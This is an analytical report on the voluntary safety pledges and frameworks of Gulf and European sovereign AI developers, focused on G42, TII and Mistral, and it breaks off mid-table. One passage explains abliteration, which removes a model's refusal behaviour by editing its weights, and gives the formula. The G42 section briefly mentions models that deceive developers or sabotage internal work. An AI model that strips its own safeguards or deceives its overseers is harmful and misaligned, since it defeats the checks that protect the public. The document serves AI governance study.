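# Safety commitments and frameworks of Gulf and European sovereign AI developers

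## Who the sovereign developers are and what a safety commitment is

A sovereign AI developer is one that a government owns, funds or promotes because it wants AI capability under its own jurisdiction. The best-known examples in the Gulf and Europe are G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and Mistral in France. G42 and Mistral signed voluntary public safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and G42 later published a document on the dangerous abilities it tests for. Any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market also has duties under the EU's AI Act, wherever it is based.

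All of these developers are currently some way behind the leaders, and a company in that position seldom has to hold back a model because it is too dangerous. It is therefore unclear whether their safety commitments would still bind them if they reached the frontier. They could get there without a technical leap. If private investment in the American laboratories collapsed, state-backed developers could increase their share of the world's most advanced model development (their "frontier share") just by continuing to spend.

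### The developers and their governments

G42 is a technology group with businesses in cloud computing, data centres and AI models. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi (Abu Dhabi Media Office) and national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (Associated Press, 2024). According to Silver Lake, an American private-equity firm that invested in G42, the board also includes Jassem Al Zaabi, chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala. Mubadala took a stake in G42 and handed over two technology companies as part of the deal, but the radio station Hit 96.7 noted that the fund did not disclose the size of the stake.

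G42 also has American owners. Microsoft is a minority shareholder, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on the board, as does Silver Lake's co-chief executive. In July 2026 an Emirati newspaper relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors (Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026)). G42 had already said it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers after American officials worried that it was too close to Beijing. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained that "we cannot work with both sides". G42 therefore counts as sovereign mainly because of who directs it, and it is harder to establish how much of it the state owns.

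Some of Abu Dhabi's most capable models come from a university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). G42's subsidiary Inception worked with it on Jais, an Arabic and English language model released in 2023. G42 and the university may also be linked through their leadership. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, an anonymous web page and so a weak source, lists Al Mubarak as the university's chairman. *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts that the university set up an Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025, with staff in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. The institute released six models under the name K2 Horizon in September 2026, and *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) covered the launch as a national achievement. G42's safety promises do not obviously cover a model that the university releases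 under its own name, however closely the two work together.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is an Abu Dhabi government research centre that makes the Falcon family of language models.

HUMAIN is also a state company. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it in May 2025, and Saudipedia's *HUMAIN* (2026) lists it among the companies of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In October 2025 the fund and the state oil company Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet under which Aramco would take a large minority stake and the fund would keep its majority, according to Saudi Gazette's *Aramco to acquire significant minority stake in HUMAIN* (2025). Bloomberg's *Middle East’s AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) treated the purchase as done. The Saudi state keeps control whether or not the deal is completed. HUMAIN has trained an Arabic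 language model, but it also builds data centres for other developers, including a 500-megawatt one for Elon Musk's xAI, as Fortune (2025) reported. It could therefore become important to frontier AI without training a frontier model of its own.

Mistral is different because private investors own most of it. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its main shareholder in September 2025 with 11%, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of about €21 billion. Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* lists Samsung, the American firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund as the lead investors. Public money also came from the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, which joined the round, and the French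 state investment bank Bpifrance was already a shareholder, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026).

The French government has helped Mistral politically as much as financially. President Macron urged large companies to do business with Mistral and presented it as a main beneficiary of a €109 billion national AI plan, according to The Daily Upside. Mistral uses the word "sovereignty" to tell customers that it trains its models in its own European data centres, offers a service there under European law, and lets them run the models on their own machines. The chips in those data centres come from the American company Nvidia, so Mistral's independence has limits.

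Two smaller European developers fit the label loosely. Black Forest Labs in Germany makes image generators, and Domyn in Italy builds language models for banks and other regulated businesses. Both are private companies, included here mainly because they are European alternatives to American suppliers and the AI Act applies to them.

Ownership would matter if private capital became scarce. Bloomberg described both Aramco and Abu Dhabi's state oil company as putting oil money into their countries' AI champions, and that money depends on the price of oil but not on venture investors' confidence. Mistral's shareholders include several of the kinds of investor that finance its American rivals, so a slump in private investment would probably hurt it too, unless European governments made up the difference. Those governments would then own more of Mistral than they do now.

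### How far behind they are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the score. About 60% of the index comes from private questions or held-out answers, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test. The scores below are from November 2026. The first is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and the others are from its *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison of twelve models that anyone can download.

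| Model | Developer | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, United States | Closed | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Open weights | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | Open weights | 35 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Open weights | 26 |
| K2 Horizon (largest version) | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | Open weights | 18 |

On this index, Mistral is 39 points behind the leading closed model and 20 behind the leading Chinese one. The twelve models include none from TII, HUMAIN or Domyn, so the index doesn't show whether theirs would score lower, but it also gives no evidence that any of the three is at the frontier. When Mistral launched its model in October, it said the model significantly outperformed every open-weight model from the United States or Europe. By November that was no longer true on this index, where a model from the American company Thinking Machines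 scored 31.

Index points are hard to interpret, and half the score does not mean half the ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) instead measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a related index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The paper gives no figure for Mistral or MBZUAI, but their models score lower than Kimi, and closed models must have reached those lower scores no later than they reached Kimi's, so both developers were at least 93 days behind. The true gap is probably larger for everyone, because laboratories may reach a score privately before releasing a model.

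A developer in the second tier on a general index can still be close to the first tier in a dangerous capability that a specific safety commitment covers. Mistral reports that Mistral Large 4 ranks among the top five models worldwide on a separate Artificial Analysis index of cybersecurity skill.

### The terms these commitments use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The definition is relative, so a model can lose this status when newer models surpass it, and a developer can reach the frontier because others have stopped advancing. No sovereign developer in the table has a frontier model today, so a promise that covers only frontier models may not yet oblige them to do anything.

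A safety framework is a developer's published document setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. One example is giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. The developer tests a model and acts if the results are close to the threshold. G42 (2025) announced thresholds for biological threats, cybersecurity and autonomous decision-making. The wording of a threshold and the choice of who judges the test matter a lot, because what counts as "real help" is a matter of judgment.

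Open weights are a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, released for anyone to download and run. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Either way, the developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can add a filter or switch the model off when it discovers a problem. After an open release, a safety framework can no longer rely on safeguards that depend on the developer's control, so testing has to happen before release. Mistral Large 4 and K2 Horizon are both open-weight models.

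Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A common estimate multiplies three figures: 6, the number of parameters at work on each piece of text, and the number of pieces, or tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the training procedure corrects the parameters. Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, gives enough detail for an example. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them on any one token, and four of the six models share a training text of 22 trillion tokens. If the largest is one of those four, the estimate is

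6 × 23 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

leaving out any training after this first stage. Regulators like the measure because a developer can work it out before training begins, when there is no model to test. It is a rough guide to danger, though. As methods improve, developers get the same ability out of fewer operations.

### Pledges, policies, contracts and laws

The word "commitment" covers several things that differ greatly in force. A pledge, such as the commitments developers signed in Seoul, is a public statement of intent, usually made alongside other companies or governments. It can't be enforced in court. A company policy, such as G42's safety framework, is usually more detailed and guides staff in their work, but the company both writes and applies it.

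A contract or licence condition is backed by a party that controls something the developer needs. The American government, for example, attaches conditions to exports of advanced chips to G42 and HUMAIN. Such conditions can be very effective while the developer needs the chips and the government cares about the conditions. A law applies whether or not the developer agrees to it, and a public authority can punish a breach. The main example here is the AI Act, under which the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

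The categories can overlap. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, so a promise under the code carries more weight than one made at a summit.

A law is normally stronger than a company policy because someone outside the company enforces it, but state ownership can make that enforcement less independent. If Abu Dhabi passed a strict AI law, its officials would have to enforce it against a company whose chairman is the emirate's deputy ruler. The problem is milder in Europe, where an EU-backed fund has invested in a company that the AI Office supervises. The private firm EQT manages that fund, which puts some distance between the two roles. Still, European governments have said emphatically that they want Mistral to succeed, and a regulator would know that when deciding whether to delay its best model.

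### Five questions for every commitment

The label on a document is therefore a poor guide to whether it would hold. Five questions get further.

1. What exactly does the developer promise? Testing a model, publishing the results and withholding the model are very different undertakings. G42 said that if a model approached a threshold it would "implement additional safeguards, modify system behaviors, or limit deployment". The "or" leaves G42 free to choose the mildest of the three.

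2. What triggers the duty? It may be an amount of training compute, a test result, a sale in Europe or a shipment of chips. Some triggers would catch a sovereign developer automatically as it grew. Others need someone to decide that the moment has come, and that person may have reasons to put it off.

3. Who can check? G42 promised yearly external reviews, but the board that oversees its framework consists of its own executives, and one of them, the general counsel Martin Edelman, also sits on the company's main board. Open weights help a little here, because outsiders can test the released model for themselves. They still cannot see what the developer found before release, or what it chose not to look for.

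4. What follows from a breach? The answer ranges from bad publicity to a fine or the loss of chip supplies. Timing matters as well as size. A penalty that arrives a year after an open-weight release does nothing about the copies already in circulation.

5. Who can change the text? A company can rewrite its own policy in an afternoon, and G42 said from the start that it would keep refining its framework. Changing a licence condition takes the government that issued it, and changing the AI Act takes the EU's legislators. None of these texts is permanent, and the people with the power to loosen them may want to do so most when a developer they favour is about to take the lead.

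## The voluntary pledges of Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2026

A voluntary pledge can cover a developer that no safety law applies to, although it is formally the weakest kind of commitment. G42, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Mistral all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Mistral also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, as did Black Forest Labs and Domyn. No Gulf developer appears on the published lists of Paris signatories.

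### What the Seoul signatories promised

The Seoul commitments spread a practice that a few companies had already begun. In 2023 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that developers write down in advance how they would handle severe risks. The first company policy to do this followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). In Seoul the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to write such policies. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, TII, xAI and Zhipu. Mistral was the only one from the European Union, and G42 and TII were the only ones from the Gulf.

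The signatories made eight commitments:

1. To assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. To set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close a model is to them.
3. To explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep the risks within those thresholds.
4. To set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to continue only if they judge that the remaining risk is below it.
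5. To keep investing in their ability to do all this.
6. To give staff the roles, responsibilities and resources to carry it out.
7. To be open with the public about how they are doing so, unless that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share further details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
8. To explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks and the developer's own framework.

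The text groups these pledges under three "outcomes", with the first five on managing risk, the sixth on accountability, and the last two on transparency. The signatories also affirmed a looser set of good practices, including red-teaming, in which insiders and outsiders try to make a model misbehave; protecting unreleased weights from theft; and giving users ways to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

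The second and fourth commitments matter most because together they make staying below the risk thresholds a condition for continuing to develop or deploy a model. If a model comes close to a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its answers, and tests it again. The thresholds apply to the risk that remains after these safeguards. If nothing can bring that risk below the threshold, the developer has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

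This is a strong promise, but the developer sets the risk threshold and also judges how close its own models are to it. In setting the threshold, it should take advice from trusted bodies, including its home government where appropriate, and respect international agreements that government has joined. It should also explain its reasoning, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and define the threshold so that it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. A developer could meet all of these conditions and still choose a threshold that none of its models is likely to reach. Two developers with different thresholds could also release equally dangerous models and both keep their word.

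The Seoul commitments do not treat open-weight releases separately, and they mention model weights only to say that developers should protect unreleased ones from theft. But under the first commitment, developers should consider how well their safeguards hold up against foreseeable misuse. Anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, and many people do, so a developer that takes this commitment seriously would have to test an open model as if its safeguards were already gone. On that reading, the commitments are quite demanding for Mistral and TII, which both release open-weight models, but neither has to accept it because no one has the authority to interpret the text for them.

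The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025. They reserved the right to change their approach as long as they explained the changes publicly.

### Who published a framework

The publication deadline, which gave signatories about nine months, was the only part of the Seoul commitments that outsiders could check. The British government was still adding organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the summit opened, according to the update log of its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

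The summit did little to enforce the deadline. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participating organisations had to present their safety frameworks away from the main venue, in hotels they had hurriedly booked around Paris. The regulatory news service MLex called the responses to earlier international commitments patchy, and experts told it that legislation might be necessary to get a clear picture of the risks. Companies that arrived without a framework probably felt little embarrassment, because the hosts had moved on to other subjects.

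METR had counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks twenty signatories, the original sixteen and four that joined later.

| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
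| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, TII, Zhipu |

60% of the signatories had kept the most easily checked promise in the document, including one of the three from the Gulf and Europe. Nine of the twelve publishers are American, and the others are G42, Cohere and Naver. The count is a year old, and any of the six could have published since.

A published framework may leave out what its signatory promised to include. METR checked the twelve documents for nine common elements. Capability thresholds appeared in nine documents, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six documents had all three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. These three elements correspond closely to the second and fourth Seoul commitments, so by this measure fewer than a third of the twenty signatories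 had written down the central promise in full.

G42 does well in METR's index, and the same six companies were the only ones whose documents contained all nine elements. However, METR recorded only whether each element was present, so a single vague sentence about halting development could earn the same mark as a detailed procedure. METR also said that including a document in the index was not an endorsement of its contents.

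TII's record is the weakest of the three, or at least the hardest to excuse. It is a government research centre, so its signature was a promise by part of the Abu Dhabi government. It has since continued to release open-weight models, including Falcon 3 in December 2024, with up to 10 billion parameters, and Falcon-H1 in May 2025, with up to 34 billion. According to METR's December 2025 count, TII had no safety framework covering either. The technical notes that usually accompany a model download would not be a substitute, because signatories in Seoul agreed to set thresholds and a procedure for stopping.

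In its defence, TII could argue that it has no frontier model and therefore nothing to write a framework about. The signatories stated that the commitments concern only frontier models, and TII's recent models are much smaller than its own Falcon 180B of 2023, let alone those of the leading American developers.

This defence is not convincing, because the signatories set a fixed deadline and did not make it conditional on having a frontier model. G42 was not at the frontier either, and it published a framework. METR also offers a sample framework for developers in this position, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", which TII could have used as a starting point.

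The missing framework matters because the strongest of the Seoul commitments, the promise to hold back a dangerous model, depends on the thresholds a framework would set. If TII or Mistral caught up with the leading developers before writing one, there would be no threshold to trigger that promise.

G42 and TII answer to the same emirate and made the same promise on the same day, but they behaved differently. G42 had American shareholders and wanted American chips, so it had outsiders to reassure. That may explain the difference better than any Abu Dhabi government policy.

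### The Paris Call of November 2026

President Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. About fifty people, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of large AI laboratories, took part in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

The signatories described the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork for their own text, so the Paris Call supplements them. They also mentioned a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", probably the appeal of 21 September 2026 in which leaders from more than twenty countries asked for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not sign that appeal, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

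The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository. In the third part, which covers warning one another of serious incidents, governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

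In the second part, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. This promise has the fewest conditions of any in the text, although the word "known" excludes risks that a developer has not looked for. Developers also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A developer that does not already use outside evaluators could argue that this wording does not require it to start.

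Developers also commit to mechanisms that can shut down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use improves on older promises about deployment, because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. But for an open-weight developer, the limit to operations "within their control" excludes most of the problem. Mistral can stop a training run or switch off its own service, but it cannot shut down the copies of Mistral Large 4 that people have downloaded.

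The signatories did address open weights in a separate clause. In it, developers acknowledge that people can strip out or get around a model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", and that this risk needs attention without giving up the benefits of open development. Abliteration is a way of deleting a model's tendency to refuse. Someone with the weights runs the model on harmful and harmless requests and compares its internal activity, which takes the form of long lists of numbers. The average difference between the two gives a direction, r, that is associated with refusing. The person then edits the model's weight matrices so that they can no longer write anything along that direction:

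W′ = W − r rᵀ W,

where r has length one. The second term is the part of each matrix's output that points along r, and subtracting it leaves the rest alone. This needs no retraining and little computing power, and it often leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact.

The clause acknowledges the risk but does not commit signatories to test a model with its safeguards removed, make removal harder or delay a release. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, signed the pledge and could take down copies of models with their safeguards removed, but the text includes no commitment to do so. The clause could still have a useful effect on how Mistral, which signed both pledges, assesses risks under the Seoul commitments. Having acknowledged abliteration in Paris, Mistral can hardly treat the removal of safeguards as unforeseeable misuse.

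### Who signed in Paris

The published lists of participants differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states, ten companies and four civil-society participants. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil-society participants are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

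The Dutch government's list, posted the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the civil-society groups and the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra states but not the missing company. Neither government labels its list as final. The discrepancy does not affect the developers discussed here, since both lists include the same three European developers and none from the Gulf.

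| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Framework on METR's list, December 2025 | Signed in Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | No |
| TII | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs | No | No | Yes |
| Domyn | No | No | Yes |
| HUMAIN | No | No | No |
| MBZUAI | No | No | No |

HUMAIN did not exist at the time of the Seoul summit, but it could have joined the pledge later, as four other organisations did. MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind the K2 Horizon models, has signed neither pledge, and it is unclear whether anyone has asked it to sign.

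Bahrain's signature commits its government to cooperate on evaluation and incident reporting, but it does not cover G42 and TII, which are in the United Arab Emirates, or HUMAIN, which is in Saudi Arabia. The Emirates did join a French initiative that week, but it appears to have been the separate text on children's safety in Élysée's *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus* (2026). Readers could easily mistake it for the Paris Call from the headline of The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

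Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Google and Meta had signed in Seoul. Only five of the sixteen original Seoul signatories signed the Paris Call: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

### The objection that there are no shared limits

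CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared risk limits. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, written before the Paris talks, called for an international body that could set common red lines for AI and verify that developers respected them. The model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. CeSIA expected voluntary principles to be abandoned, bypassed or ignored.

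The idea of common limits was already familiar in Paris. Before the February 2025 summit, CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* proposed that governments take the first steps towards international risk thresholds. It quoted the French envoy Anne Bouverot, who wanted that summit to "move to concrete actions" rather than produce further voluntary commitments, though France hosted another voluntary commitment twenty-one months later.

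Macron defended the text by pointing to what the participants had been able to agree on. He named three priorities: independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and responsibility for the companies that develop them. A defender could add that a common threshold means little if two laboratories test for biological risk in different ways, so it makes sense to agree on the tests first. The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the pledge includes outside limits wherever a government has set them.

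The point about measurement is sound but only partly answers CeSIA, because some limits need no fine measurement. Governments could have agreed, for example, that nobody should release a model's weights before an outside body has tested whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. The reference to national standards also adds little for Mistral, which already has to comply with the AI Act. It would be most useful in countries without such standards, but developers there would have nothing to comply with.

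The comparison with Seoul also supports CeSIA's position. In 2024, each signatory at least promised to set its own risk thresholds and to withhold any model it could not bring below them. The Paris Call contains no thresholds and no promise to withhold a model. Black Forest Labs and Domyn, which signed only in Paris, have therefore never made that promise at an international summit.

### How the pledges answer the five questions

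The two pledges complement each other. Mistral is the only developer in the table above that has promised both to withhold an intolerably dangerous model and to be able to shut down the models it runs. G42 and TII have made only the first promise, and Black Forest Labs and Domyn only the second. Both texts are heavily qualified. "As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight Seoul commitments, and the Paris clause on independent evaluation has two qualifiers in one sentence.

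The duties in the Seoul text apply when a developer reaches the frontier, but nobody is responsible for announcing that one has. The signatories measure the frontier by "the most advanced models", and it is unclear whether these include models that a laboratory has built but not released. If they do, a developer could match the best public model and still claim to be behind the frontier. The Paris Call places duties on "developers of frontier models" but does not define the term. Signatories evidently did not have to fit that description, since one of them makes image generators.

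Compliance is harder to verify for the Gulf signatories than for the others. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer can withhold sensitive details from the public but should share them with trusted bodies, such as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Anthropic or Microsoft, that government is an outside party, at least in principle. But TII is owned by its home government, and G42's chairman is its home government's national security adviser. Outsiders such as METR can see whether a framework exists, but not whether anyone followed it.

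The Paris Call could do better on this point, because its signatories support independent evaluation and a public repository of results. In the Élysée's text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Dutch version has the same list, but the Canadian one omits "verification". The French version is probably authoritative, since France was the host. However, the word appears in a preamble and does not oblige anyone to allow verification.

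Neither pledge provides a penalty, and the consequences of a breach can be mild. Ten months after the Seoul deadline, Mistral still had no framework on METR's list, yet in 2026 it joined the Paris Call alongside companies that had published theirs. Bad publicity may worry Mistral, which sells to banks and ministries, but it probably matters less to TII, which depends on the government of Abu Dhabi for its existence.

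The promises are also easy to change. A Seoul signatory can rewrite its thresholds at any time if it explains why publicly, and there is no procedure for leaving. More important changes may come through the Paris Call, whose signatories have yet to write the common evaluation framework they announced. As signatories, Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Domyn can claim a say in it. G42, TII and HUMAIN cannot unless they sign, and they could later refuse to be judged by tests they did not help design.

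## G42's Frontier AI Safety Framework

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, just before the deadline the Seoul signatories had accepted. In December 2025 it was still the only framework from a Gulf or European sovereign developer on METR's list, so it is the best evidence of what such a developer will promise in detail. G42 wrote it with METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk.

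The framework resembles those of the American laboratories in its basic structure. G42 tests its models for particular dangerous abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have safeguards that stop customers from misusing it and security that stops outsiders from stealing its weights. If G42 cannot provide these, it must restrict the model or pause its development.

### The two capability thresholds

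A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, whether by giving detailed advice or by automating some of the work. It also reaches the threshold if it helps someone design a new weapon "with substantially greater potential for damage".

The cybersecurity threshold covers the automation of "powerful cyber offensive operations" that could cause critical damage, whether or not the targets are secured. METR quotes it alongside OpenAI's comparable threshold, part of which is narrower because it refers to "reasonably hardened targets". A model that could seriously damage only poorly protected systems might therefore meet G42's threshold but not that part of OpenAI's.

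Both of G42's definitions describe a situation without giving a measurement. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study that quotes much of G42's text, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that G42 does not specify what test score would be worrying. The biological threshold also has no baseline, so G42 could excuse a dangerous model on the grounds that other recent models are just as helpful. OpenAI rules out that excuse by comparing the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools.

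G42 started with a longer list of risks, including autonomous operations in specialised fields. It then worked with METR and SaferAI to narrow the list, prioritising capabilities that had a large potential impact and that it could feasibly measure and monitor. This is sensible for a first version, because a threshold is of little use if nobody can test for it, but it tends to exclude the risks that researchers understand least.

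In its press release, G42 also announced a threshold for "autonomous decision-making risks", but the framework has no such threshold. G42's own summary lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as "potential future additions".

### What the thresholds leave out

In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, G42's is one of four that cover neither automated AI research nor loss of control. The other three are Meta's, Cohere's and Nvidia's. The remaining eight cover at least one of these dangers.

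Automated AI research means using a model to do the work of the people who build models. Abilities of every kind, including dangerous ones, could then improve faster than a developer can test for them. OpenAI's first threshold for this is a model that helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must have stronger security in place when a model reaches that threshold. G42 has no equivalent threshold, so one of its models could greatly speed up the development of its successor without triggering any new safeguard.

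Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. G42's deployment safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing "products deployed externally". They do not address a model that deceives its developers or sabotages work inside the company. Such a model would cross a threshold only if it also had the biological or cyber abilities that G42 tests for.

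G42 has said that it may add a threshold for autonomous operation, but the framework might still lack one for models that resist their developer's control. G42 describes the category as unsupervised decisions with critical implications, especially in healthcare or defence. This mainly concerns how customers use a system, such as a hospital that lets software choose treatments without a doctor. G42 plans to decide on additions during its regular reviews, taking into account near misses, expert recommendations and changes in industry standards.

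These omissions were defensible for a company well behind the leading developers, but they would matter much more for one at the frontier, because a developer's strongest model is usually the most useful one for building its next model.

The framework also has a smaller gap in its treatment of weapons. Once a model crosses either threshold, G42 promises to stop determined users from reliably getting advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But a model that was dangerous only in chemistry would cross neither threshold, so the promise would not apply to it. This is odd because the public leaderboard G42 launched with the framework tests models for chemistry risks.

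### How and when G42 tests a model

Testing has two stages. The first uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. To test language models in biology, G42 names LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills, and WMDP-Bio, which uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In cybersecurity, it names Cybench, which consists of hacking-competition tasks, and eyeballvul, which tests whether a model can find known weaknesses in open-source software.

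G42 also plans to test specialised models trained on DNA, proteins and chemical molecules by comparing their predictions with new research. It acknowledges that less earlier work exists on evaluating these models or reducing their risks. Including them is a strength of the framework, because a model that designs proteins may help someone design a pathogen even if it answers questions poorly.

In the first stage, G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant open benchmarks than another organisation's model that is "definitively below" it. G42 can then skip the second stage. For example, suppose another company has thoroughly tested and cleared a model that scores 60% on WMDP-Bio. A G42 model that scored 55% would need no further biological testing if it also scored lower on the other relevant benchmarks.

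The shortcut saves a smaller developer from repeating expensive experiments, but it is not fully reliable. The other company may have used a different threshold, and further training can make a model more capable than its benchmark score indicates. The second problem matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

However, the shortcut becomes less useful as G42 catches up. Once its model outperforms every model that other developers or evaluators have cleared, it has no cleared model to be compared with. This is one of the few parts of the framework that would automatically become stricter if G42 reached the frontier.

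If the benchmarks cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 runs in-depth tests. In biology, it compares a model's answers about weapons development with what experts can do. A more ambitious option is a laboratory trial in which people attempt realistic but safe procedures with and without the model's help. In cybersecurity, G42 tests whether a model can break into secured targets in a safe environment. The threshold also covers unsecured targets, so a model could cross it and still fail the in-depth test.

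For these in-depth tests, G42 promises to bring out a model's full ability by improving its prompts, training it further, giving it tools and overcoming its refusals. The framework says G42 "may" also test Arabic or Hindi models in those languages, but does not commit it to doing so. Such tests could be one of the more useful contributions from a Gulf developer, because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in another language.

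G42 tests its models throughout their life and watches for dangerous abilities after release. At least every six months, it must report detailed results for its most advanced models to its governance board and executive leadership committee. It has not promised to publish those reports. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to have outsiders repeat G42's evaluations, so they gave it no credit for this.

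### The four deployment levels and four security levels

Each threshold has a Deployment Mitigation Level, which sets how well G42 must prevent misuse of a product, and a Security Mitigation Level, which sets how well it must protect the model's weights and sensitive data. The table summarises the text as Stelling and colleagues quote it.

| Level | Deployment: preventing misuse | Security: preventing theft |
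|---|---|---|
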